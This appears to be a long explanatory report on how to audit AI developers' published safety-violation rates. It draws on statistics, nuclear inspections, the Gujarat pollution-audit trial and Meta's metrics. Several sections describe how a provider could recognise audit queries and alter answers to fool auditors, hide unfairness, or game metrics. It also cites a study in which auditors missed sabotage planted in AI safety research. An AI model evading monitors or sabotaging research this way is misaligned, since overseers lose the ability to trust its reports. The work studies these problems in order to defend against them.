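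Random errors in the trusted answers do little harm. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately reversed up to 10% of their trusted answers, the average correlation between ten judges' errors rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a mistake that the experts share with the judges would not be counted as an error.

Having experts check random sessions for shared mistakes is expensive when violations are rare. In the invented example, about one in 590 of the sessions that both parties consider harmless is a violation, so finding ten violations among them would take about 5,900 expert reviews.

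Planting violations takes much less work. Suppose someone outside both teams adds 200 realistic sessions with known violations to the log before the invented developer's detector runs, and the audit later includes them. On average, the developer would miss 136 and the auditor 68. All 68 would be among the developer's 136, compared with about 46 if their misses were unrelated. The planted cases would therefore show both which violations the auditor misses and how much its misses overlap with the developer's.

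The planted cases also measure the share of violations that the auditor recognises, here 132 of 200, or 66%. Dividing by this share, the usual correction for missed violations, raises the audited rate from 0.33% to 0.50%. The uncertainty in the 66% alone gives a range of about 0.45% to 0.56% for the corrected rate. The auditor must leave the planted sessions out of the violation rate, and should also plant harmless sessions to measure false alarms.

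The correction is accurate only to the extent that planted violations resemble real ones. If the planted ones were more obvious and the auditor recognised 90% of them, the corrected rate would be 0.37%. The developer and the auditor must also be unable to tell which sessions are planted, or they may examine those more carefully.

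## Detecting and deterring deliberate false reports

A developer may also publish a figure that it knows is wrong. An auditor with a random sample can test the figure without knowing why it might be wrong. In the invented example, the published rate of 0.20% implies about four violations in 2,000 random sessions. Suppose the auditor finds ten. If the published rate were correct, a sample of that size would contain that many or more only about 0.8% of the time.

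Before reading the sessions, the auditor has to decide how many violations will trigger an alarm. In the invented example, the true rate of 0.50% implies ten violations on average, so an alarm set at ten would detect the false figure 54% of the time. An alarm set at eight would detect it 78% of the time but also go off for 5% of developers whose published rate of 0.20% is correct. Even with the alarm set at ten, auditors who tested 100 of these correct figures would have about a 55% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

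An alarm is evidence that the figure is wrong, but not that anyone lied. To look for tampering, the auditor can rerun the developer's detector on the sampled sessions. If the detector flags a session that the log lists as unflagged, either someone changed the verdict or the detector has changed since. If it misses the same violations again, a weak detector is the more likely explanation.

### How nuclear inspectors test declarations

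IAEA inspectors check declarations from operators who might be hiding a theft. A nuclear facility's opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock, should be roughly zero. Anyone who removed material would have to falsify the declared contents of some items to keep this total near zero. The inspectors remeasure a random sample of items and compare the results with the declarations. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) describes two tests that inspectors apply to the differences.

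The item-by-item test subtracts each item's measured amount from its declared amount, then divides the difference by the declared amount. A typical rule is to raise an alarm if this ratio exceeds three standard deviations of the operator's and inspector's combined measurement error.

The D statistic (D for "difference") adds up the differences and scales them to the whole stock. For a sample of n items out of N:

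D = N × (sum of declared − measured amounts in the sample) ÷ n

An alarm follows if D exceeds about three of its own standard deviations.

D is calculated like the difference estimator but with the opposite sign, so the declared total minus D estimates the true total. In the invented audit that found seven missed violations and one false flag, D is 1,000,000 × (1 − 7) ÷ 2,000 = −3,000, so the estimate is 2,000 − (−3,000) = 5,000 violations.

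The two tests are good at detecting different kinds of falsification. Suppose someone has removed 8 kg of plutonium from a store of 200 items, each declared to hold 1 kg, and inspectors remeasure 50 of them. The measurement errors are those in one of Burr and colleagues' simulations, where the inspector's random error is 5% and the other errors are much smaller. An item triggers an alarm if it appears to be more than about 15% short, and the D test triggers one if the estimated total shortfall exceeds about 5.3 kg.

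| Hypothetical store | Chance of an item alarm | Chance of a D alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 7% | 0.1% |
| 8 items empty | 91% | 68% |
| 40 items short by 20% | over 99% | 85% |
| All 200 items short by 4% | 49% | 94% |

The item test is better at catching a few large falsifications, because one empty item in the sample is enough to reveal the deception. It is much worse at detecting small shortfalls in every item, since a 4% shortfall is smaller than the typical measurement error. The D test catches this case because the small shortfalls add up, while the random errors partly cancel.

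Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) write in *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic* that the IAEA's sampling plans assume only the item-by-item test. They investigate whether adding the D test would let inspectors check fewer items and still meet the required detection probability.

The D test's chance of detecting falsification is easy to overestimate. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* (1987), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that falsification itself makes D more variable, because D depends on how many falsified items happen to be in the sample. In the hypothetical store with eight empty items, each empty item in the sample adds 4 kg to D. An inspector who ignored this extra variation would calculate a 94% chance of detection instead of 68%.

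### How measurement error limits the tests

Measurement error limits how low inspectors can set alarm thresholds. With a threshold of three standard deviations, an honestly reported item triggers an alarm about 0.13% of the time, so a sample of 50 such items has about a 7% chance of at least one false alarm. At two standard deviations, the chance would be about 68%, and most honest facilities would face an investigation.

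Similar reasoning shows how precise D has to be. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold must be 1.65 standard deviations above zero. For a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, it must also be 1.65 standard deviations below 8 kg. Both are possible only if the standard deviation of D is at most 8 ÷ 3.3, or about 2.4 kg.

Checking more items reduces only part of the error. In the simplest model that Burr and colleagues discuss, where errors don't depend on an item's size, the variance of D is:

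N² × (random error variance ÷ n + systematic error variance)

A systematic error, such as a badly calibrated instrument, affects every measurement in an inspection in the same way. If the inspector's systematic error were 3%, a value that Burr and colleagues call quite large, it would contribute 6 kg to the standard deviation of D in the hypothetical store. The alarm threshold would be at least 18 kg, so the test would usually miss a loss of 8 kg even if the inspectors measured all 200 items.

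Inspectors also have to estimate the size of these errors from earlier inspections. In Burr and colleagues' simulations, two earlier inspections with two items each gave an estimate of D's standard deviation that was probably too uncertain to use. They suggest that three to five inspections with ten items each are typically feasible.

An AI auditor usually gives yes-or-no verdicts, so its measurement errors are wrong verdicts. If the auditor in the invented example mistakes one in 1,000 harmless sessions for a violation, it will add about two apparent violations to a sample of 2,000. Even if the published rate of 0.20% were correct, the auditor would then find ten or more apparent violations about 8% of the time, compared with 0.8% without these errors. Auditors therefore need to measure how often honest reviewers disagree about the same sessions before they treat disagreement as a sign of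 falsification.

### When a false report stops paying

A developer that knows the audit rule can weigh the benefit of a false report against the risk. Suppose a false report is worth g to the developer if it succeeds, and the auditor detects it with probability d. On detection, the developer loses the gain and pays a penalty L. Compared with an honest report, the false one has an expected value of:

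(1 − d) × g − d × L

The false report doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which rearranges to:

d × (g + L) ≥ g

The detection probability times the sum of the gain and the penalty must at least equal the gain.

Suppose the invented developer knew that its true rate was 0.50% and that publishing 0.20% would bring in an extra $10 million. The table shows the smallest penalty that would deter the developer from doing so, with alarm thresholds that keep the chance of a false alarm below 1%.

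| Invented example: audits | Violations that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detection | Smallest deterrent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.4% | 11% | $82 million |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.8% | 54% | $8.4 million |
| 5,000 | 19 | 0.7% | 91% | $1.0 million |

A penalty that deters a large understatement may not deter a small one. If the developer published 0.40% instead of 0.20%, 2,000 audits would detect it only about 5% of the time. Even if the developer's gain were a third as large, the penalty would have to be about $65 million to deter the misstatement.

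The gain that matters for deterrence is what the developer saves by lying instead of improving. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake an asset figure at a cost of 0.2. The loan is worth 1 and getting caught costs 1, so an applicant who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who gets away with it. Faking saves 0.4, so the lender has to detect it at least 20% of the time to deter it. The applicant fakes the figure if the chance of detection is 5% and earns the credential if it is 40%.

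By the same logic, if the invented developer could reduce its violations to 0.20% for $3 million, lying would save it only $3 million. With 2,000 audits, a penalty of about $2.5 million would be enough to deter it. Making systems cheaper to fix therefore also reduces the penalty needed to deter false reports.

### The right mix of audits and penalties

A regulator could save money by doing few audits and imposing huge penalties, but honest developers would bear some of the cost. Under the penalties in the table, a developer that correctly published a rate of 0.20% would face an expected penalty from false alarms of about $300,000 with 500 audits and $7,000 with 5,000.

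Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an organisation that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers maximum penalties and minimal detection. A planner who counts that harm would audit more and punish less. In a simple version of their model, the best level of auditing is the lowest one that deters faking, since more auditing only produces false accusations.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an agency that pays benefits based on applicants' own claims. They assume that when several patterns of behaviour are stable, applicants settle on the one worst for the agency. In their example, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to 2. The fine for falsely claiming 2 is 4, and each audit costs the agency 1.

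If the agency audits a share p of the claims for 2, a false claim brings in 2 − 4p on average and an honest claim brings in 1, so the two are equal when p is a quarter. When p rises from just below a quarter to just above it, applicants switch from all claiming 2 to all telling the truth, and the agency's payoff rises from about 0.25 to about 1.9. At exactly a quarter, applicants are indifferent and may all lie, so the agency should audit slightly more than a quarter of these claims. Auditing much more only adds to its costs.

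A fixed audit budget can fail to deter lying even when it seems large enough. Suppose the agency can audit one claim for every five applicants. If only the half entitled to 2 claimed it, the agency could audit 40% of those claims, more than enough to deter lying. But if everyone claimed 2, it could audit only 20%, and applicants would gain by lying. An AI regulator with a fixed number of auditors could face the same problem if many developers began to misreport at once.

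Das and colleagues also find that the agency gains nothing by waiting to see the overall pattern of claims before it sets its audit rates. The result requires that fines rise at most in proportion to payments and that no single claim noticeably changes the overall pattern. The second condition may not hold for AI, because a few companies develop the leading models.

In one model, raising the penalty for a false report never makes the agency or society worse off, because audits never accuse an honest applicant. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a different conclusion because audits in their model sometimes accuse honest applicants. Auditors of AI developers make mistakes too, so their model is the better guide to setting penalties.

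Both models assume the auditor announces the audit rates and sticks to them. If the rates are secret, developers will respond to the detection probability they expect, which may be lower than the actual one.

### When auditors and users get different answers

When auditors query a live system, the developer may also recognise them and treat them differently from users. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta monitored the terms Japanese regulators used to search its public advertisement library for scams, and deleted the scam advertisements those searches would find. The regulators' results would then have understated how many scams users saw.

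The simplest check is to compare answers from the official audit channel with answers from ordinary customer accounts. Suppose an auditor sends 2,000 prompts through each, drawn at random from the same pool, and finds four violations in the audit channel and ten in the customer accounts. If the system treated both alike, at least ten of the 14 violations would fall in the customer accounts about 9% of the time by chance. This is much weaker evidence than finding ten violations when a published rate implies four, because here both counts are subject to sampling error. With 10,000 prompts in each channel and counts of 20 and 50, the probability would be well below 0.1%.

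To rule out innocent causes, the auditor should run both tests at the same time and with the same settings, then ask the developer to explain any remaining difference.

Auditors can also hide check queries among the others. These are queries to which the auditor already knows the system's normal answer, perhaps from a customer account. Suppose the provider alters m of its n answers, the auditor has included k check queries, and each one has a probability q of going unrecognised. Godinot and colleagues calculate the probability of detecting the alteration as:

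1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

The formula has the same form as the one for finding at least one violation in a sample.

Detection is unlikely when the provider needs to alter only a few answers. Godinot and colleagues' main example is an audit of whether a model gives favourable answers equally often to two groups. With 400 queries split equally between the groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. If each check query has an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the auditor would detect the changes 2% of the time with five check queries and 18% of the time with 50.

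Audits of rare violations have the same weakness. Suppose 2,000 live queries to the invented developer's system would produce ten violations, and the developer altered six of those answers to match its published rate. With q = 80%, an auditor using 50 randomly chosen check queries would detect the alteration only about 11% of the time. Using just three queries that had already produced violations in customer accounts, the auditor would detect it about 86% of the time, because six in ten of the violating answers are altered, provided the system normally repeats the violation.

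The auditor must keep private the data it uses to check a provider's answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that if a provider knows exactly which answers the auditor would find plausible, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. An auditor who relies on a public test set therefore has little protection against this.

Even private check data may not be enough to expose a dishonest provider. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated an auditor that held a private set of labelled examples and flagged a provider as dishonest if its answers disagreed with too many of the labels. Honest models also disagreed with the labels on roughly 10–20% of examples, so the threshold had to allow for that much disagreement. When the task was to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, the amount of unfairness a provider could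 hide fell to zero as the number of examples grew. In the other three cases in that experiment, a provider could still hide some unfairness even with 5,000 examples.

### Audits the provider can't recognise

A stronger approach is to prevent the provider from learning which answers the auditor examines. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol with three steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate queries.
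2. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically.
3. The auditor retrieves a random part of the answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without revealing which ones.

A provider that wants to mislead the auditor must then alter answers throughout the candidate set. The auditor can still include check queries, and sees no more of the provider's answers than in an ordinary audit.

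Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect on three datasets, using candidate sets twice as large as the audit sample. They assumed that the provider wanted to hide half the unfairness in its model and each check query had an 80% chance of going unrecognised. The table shows the lowest and highest of their seven results with 50 check queries.

| Model's task and the groups compared | Answers altered, ordinary audit | Answers altered, hidden audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit |
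|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Detecting hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

In both cases, the provider has to alter about four times as many answers in a set twice as large, so the altered share roughly doubles. This helps the auditor considerably when the provider has a lot to hide. But the hate speech model's gap was only 0.8 percentage points, and its smaller group made up only 8% of the data, so a few changes were enough to hide the gap and the auditor would probably miss them.

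The retrieval step took only about four seconds for an 8-gigabyte database, and binary verdicts on a million sessions would take up far less space. The protocol's main limitation is that the provider knows the candidate set and can still alter answers across the whole set. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary use if the candidate queries don't resemble it.

A provider could also change its model after the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, by Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), considers a provider that can change its model freely as long as its answers to the audited queries stay the same. If the model is flexible enough to fit any data, an auditor can't infer anything certain about its other answers from the audited ones, and no method of choosing queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling. Their experiments suggest that large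 models are particularly hard to audit for this reason. To check later behaviour, an auditor should therefore repeat the audit with new random queries.

### Bounding harm when a platform optimises the metric

A platform can improve a safety metric without making false statements if the metric depends on things that don't affect harm. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study recommendation systems that auditors score with a detector of harmful content. Two posts with the same harmful meaning may receive different scores because of their wording. The platform's average score can therefore fall while users see just as much harmful content.

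Their solution is to publish groups of posts with equivalent meanings and give every post the highest score in its group. Rewording within a group then makes no difference to the metric. Let M be the average score over everything the platform shows, and α the lowest group score among the harmful groups. Every harmful post adds at least α to the total, so:

share of harmful content ≤ M ÷ α + η

The last term, η, is an upper limit on the share of content with the wrong harm label. The bound holds whatever mix of the listed posts the platform shows, so the auditor doesn't need to know the platform's motives. With M = 0.20, α = 0.85 and no labelling errors, at most 23.5% of the content is harmful.

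Burnat and Davidson tested the method on 500 randomly generated catalogues of content, with a simulated platform that maximised its own benefit while keeping the audit score at or below 0.20. When the auditor scored each post separately, all the content the platform showed was harmful. With group scores, an average of 11.6% was harmful. The catalogues were artificial, and each harmful group contained a high-scoring post by design, so the improvement on a real platform could be much smaller.

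The bound depends heavily on the harmful group the detector recognizes least well. If no post in one harmful group scored above 0.05, the bound would be 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4, or 400% of the content, which is useless. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such groups separately as uncertified until the detector improves.

The auditor also can't use an average labelling error for η. If 2% of posts have the wrong label, the platform might show mostly those posts, so the error could affect far more than 2% of what users see. The auditor has to check every post in the harmful groups or establish an error limit that holds for each one.

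The bound holds for the exact value of M, but an auditor would usually estimate M from a sample. With 2,000 randomly selected views and an average score of 0.20, the 95% upper bound on M is at most about 0.215, which raises the limit on harmful content from 23.5% to about 25%. Sampling error is therefore a minor problem here compared with a weak detector or wrong labels. The guarantee also covers only the posts and groups the auditor has published, so the auditor has to update the list as new content appears.

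## How accurate and independent auditors are

Every estimate so far relies on the auditor's verdicts and corrects for violations that an honest auditor overlooks. An auditor may also leave out a violation, or avoid looking for one, because the developer pays for the audit. Some of the best evidence on how large this effect can be comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers had independent engineers repeat pollution auditors' measurements.

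### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

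In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year trial with 473 plants, most of them textile factories. They randomly selected 233 plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, on average 45,000 rupees, whatever the plant's readings were.
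- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at a sample of these plants.

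Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in boiler smoke, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Auditors also reported 73% of their particulate readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were, so some may have run more cleanly on audit days. This can't explain the whole gap, because plants in both systems had advance notice, yet audit firms that worked in both reported differently in each. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system. The firms could evidently report more violations but had little reason to when the plant was paying them.

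The table covers all the pollutants in the trial. Its figures are approximate because they combine several of the trial's estimates.

| System | Readings above the limit, repeat measurements | Readings above the limit, auditors' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 44.3% | 15.5% |
| New | 38.5% | 33.1% |

The new system cut the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant from 28.8% to 5.4%, a drop of about 80%. Under the old system, auditors reported about 35% as many violations as the colleges found, and the new system raised this to 86%.

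If the auditor in the invented example reported only 35% of violations, the audited rate would settle at about 0.18%, slightly below the developer's published 0.20%. The audit would then appear to confirm a figure that is less than half the true rate. If the auditor reported 86% of violations, the audited rate would be 0.43%. Nobody has measured these shares for AI auditors, but the example shows that a conflict of interest can distort an audit's result more than a small sample can.

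### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.41. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from a research network that the researchers belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

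The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this reflects how the regulator used its powers. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. The size of the average effect is uncertain because a few plants in the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

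In a second experiment, doubling government inspections from two to four a year did not have the same effect. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but a preliminary analysis in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to the trial's funder, found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers suggest that the threat of punishment was still too remote.

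In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to plants, which pay a fixed price.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The conflict of interest also exists outside pollution auditing. The audited party hires the auditor in every third-party audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of. Raji and colleagues, who apply the Gujarat results to AI, also cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. AI auditors are probably susceptible to such pressures too. The size of the bias could be very different, though, because Gujarat's audit market was unusually bad. Plants there could buy a report for less than the cost of the measurements.

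The trial also can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the new system got every change. Reported pollution jumped at those plants when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with a higher fee and no checks could keep the money and report as before, and an auditor who faced checks but still needed plants to rehire them would benefit from a reputation for leniency. A regulator that borrowed only one part for AI should therefore not expect the full effect.

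Random assignment would be harder for AI because it requires enough qualified auditors. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that developers may draw their auditors from a narrow group, and recommends early access for auditors the developer has not selected. An AI auditor may also need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues propose assignments of more than a year for complex audits, but the supplier audits suggest that longer relationships could make auditors more lenient.

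Random rechecks would reveal less when violations are rare. Suppose the auditor in the invented example reads 2,000 sessions and leaves out 65% of the violations. A second reviewer who rechecked a random 20% would read 400 sessions, containing two violations on average, and would have a 27% chance of seeing none of the violations the auditor left out. In Gujarat, where about 40% of readings were over the limit, a few rechecks could expose a dishonest auditor. For AI, planted violations would again be a much more efficient test.

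A bonus for accuracy could also backfire if the right verdict is a matter of judgement. Pollution auditors and the engineering colleges used the same instruments and procedures, so a large difference between their readings was informative. But two honest reviewers can disagree about whether a chatbot deceived someone. If an auditor's pay depended on agreeing with a second reviewer, they might report the verdict they expected that reviewer to give instead of their own.

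Rules about auditors' finances are easier to adopt. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the AI company they audit, and that everyone else involved disclose any equity they hold. They also propose public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same company, and waiting periods before staff move between auditor and developer. These rules would remove some motives for leniency, but a developer that chooses its own auditor could still choose a lenient one.

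### EY's examination of Meta's metrics

Even an independent auditor may answer a narrower question than readers assume. In May 2022, the accounting firm Ernst & Young reported on figures Meta had published about rule-breaking content on Facebook and Instagram in the fourth quarter of 2021. The figures included its prevalence, how much content Meta acted on and how much it later restored.

EY's report appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls*. EY examined management's claims that Meta had effective controls over how it prepared the figures and that it had calculated them according to its stated criteria. EY followed the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and assessed the controls against COSO, a general framework for internal control. It concluded that both claims were "fairly stated, in all material respects".

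The controls included calculating each metric at least twice with separate software. Meta says it investigates any difference above 0.1% before publication. This is a good way to find programming errors, but if both calculations use the same labels, a wrong label will affect them equally.

EY stated that it gave no opinion or assurance on Meta's content rules, or on how the company identified, labelled and acted on violations. Meta's counts could be correct even if many of its moderation decisions were wrong. For example, Meta acted on 5.5 million pieces of violent and graphic content on Instagram during the quarter and restored 2.5 million. Some of the restored content may have come from earlier quarters, and restoring can mean just removing a warning screen, but Meta still reversed a very large number of its own decisions.

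An audit of a safety metric may therefore answer any of three questions:

1. Did the developer calculate the metric as described?
2. Are the underlying verdicts right?
3. Does the metric capture the harm that people care about?

EY answered only the first question. The hypothetical developer would pass the same kind of examination despite the violations it missed, because it calculated its published rate correctly from its own flags.

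### Whether the verdicts are right

Meta now publishes some evidence on the second question, but it is based on Meta's own measurements. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that about one in ten content removals was an error. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), "enforcement precision" averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

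Precision doesn't measure how many violations Meta missed. The invented developer, for example, misses most violations even though most of its flags are correct. Prevalence does include missed violations because it comes from a sample of all views. At least two reviewers label each item, and a third settles disagreements. This reduces careless mistakes but not mistakes the reviewers share.

Changes in labelling can also look like changes in safety. In the third quarter of 2025, the reported prevalence of nudity and of violent content rose on both platforms, and that of bullying rose on Facebook. Meta attributed the increases largely to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked. If so, either the earlier figures were too low or the new ones are too high, and checking the calculation would not show which. An auditor could find out by having the same reviewers label samples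 from both periods without knowing each item's period.

The labelling will soon change again. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that AI tools will help measure prevalence in its next reports. An auditor would then need to test these tools against trusted labels and check whether any change in the published figures began when Meta started using them.

### Whether the metric captures the harm

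The third question is about the choice of metric, and an auditor could agree with every verdict without answering it. In June 2026 the CCDH, the campaign group that had also tested GPT-5, published a study of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress. The study compared the six months before Meta relaxed its content rules in 2025 with the six months after. Japan Today's *Threats to U.S. lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) reports that violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025.

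Both statements could be true. Hateful conduct and violent threats fall under different rules, and prevalence counts only what the current rules forbid. Prevalence is also an average over all views, so it can hide a large increase for a small group. Suppose prevalence was 0.025%, and threats against politicians made up 1% of the violating views. If those threats quadrupled and nothing else changed, prevalence would rise to about 0.026%, and Meta would report "0.02% to 0.03%" both times.

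The CCDH's study is weak evidence that the new rules caused the increase. Political events may have provoked more threats, and comparing two periods can't separate the two causes. The CCDH is also a critic of Meta with its own interest in the result. But the study shows why an auditor should ask who is harmed, as well as how common the harm is. An AI developer's average violation rate could mask a high rate among children, or give a rude reply the same weight as a deleted database.

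### Grading an auditor's independence

People often describe an auditor as simply independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 in three respects:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | Same model, prompts and tools | The audited agent |
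| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The company that runs or hosts the agent |
| 2 | A separate organisation paid by the audited company | Different vendor's model and tools, at most a shared cloud | Only a provider that fabricates records before signing them |
| 3 | A party that a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

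The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that strength in one area doesn't compensate for weakness in another, because a developer seeking an undeserved good result needs to exploit only one weakness. For example, if a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the developer's own model to read the agent's own account of its actions, the audit gets a 3 for control but a 0 overall. If a company won't disclose which technology it uses, the grade for shared technology can't exceed 1.

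Gujarat's old auditors would get a 2 for control, because they were separate firms but the plants they audited paid them. The reform raised this to a 3 and added checks on accuracy. The trial therefore suggests that the top two grades can differ greatly in practice.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different kinds of audit would reveal, but they chose the parameters instead of measuring them. For example, they assume that an auditor paid by the audited company reports 90% of the faults it catches. With that assumption, an audit with a grade of 2 in all three respects would catch and report about 46% of the faults that the developer had missed, for three of the four types of fault they consider. If the auditor reported only 35%, as in Gujarat, the result would be about 18%. (The Gujarat figure also reflects measurements that auditors never took, so the two percentages are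 not quite comparable.)

Ghanem and Al-Bander's results for internal audits are just as sensitive to parameter values. When an internal team reports the findings of a second AI agent from the same model family, the audit reveals 5.9% of the faults of the types that agent could detect. Changing two parameters to other plausible values gives results from 2.0% to 15.7%. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn readers not to treat such numbers as expected detection rates for real systems.

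Using the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade discards useful information, even in the proposal's own model. There, an internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 reveals at least 52% of every type of fault, while an audit with three 2s reveals as little as 46% of some types. The internal team still gets the lower overall grade. Averaging the grades would be worse, because the average overstates the protection in 92% of the 64 possible combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. The proposal therefore requires auditors to publish all three grades alongside the overall one.

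### Measuring the auditor's accuracy

A fully independent auditor can still be bad at finding violations. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that AI-assisted human auditors missed most of the flaws that a researcher had planted in AI safety research.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to state how often the auditor raises false alarms and, where someone has measured it, how well the auditor detects faults. Either number alone can mislead, since an auditor who flagged every session would catch every violation but also flag every session without one.

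Whoever tests the auditor also needs to be independent. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that repeated the measurements were not allowed to audit the plants in the trial, so they had no reason to please those plants as future clients. But Duflo and colleagues warn that, over a longer period, the colleges could begin to collude with the auditors.

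## What audits of AI developers now provide

To estimate an AI system's violation rate with a stated error, and to deter the developer from misreporting it, an auditor needs six things:

- a written definition of a violation, fixed before anyone reads the cases
- a complete log of cases
- the developer's verdict on every case
- a random sample that the auditor draws
- freedom to publish the result
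- a penalty for false reports

Without the developer's verdicts, the auditor can still make an estimate but has to read more cases. The main American pledges and bills of 2026 would bring more outsiders into AI companies, but none guarantees all six, and none requires the outsiders to check a published violation rate.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the auditors' reports.

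The outside reviewer therefore assesses the company's controls. As with EY's examination of Meta, the controls can pass even if many of the underlying verdicts are wrong.

The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired before there is a standard to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

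Companies have kept earlier promises of this kind unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) used public disclosures to score companies on eight commitments from 2023. Scores varied widely, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would make outside audits compulsory. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its audit rules depend on a company's size over the past three years:

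| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit of compliance |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier's assessment of adequacy |

Every large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI system carrying out a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. Once a year, a third party would audit whether the developer had complied with its framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it, although the government would set minimum requirements.

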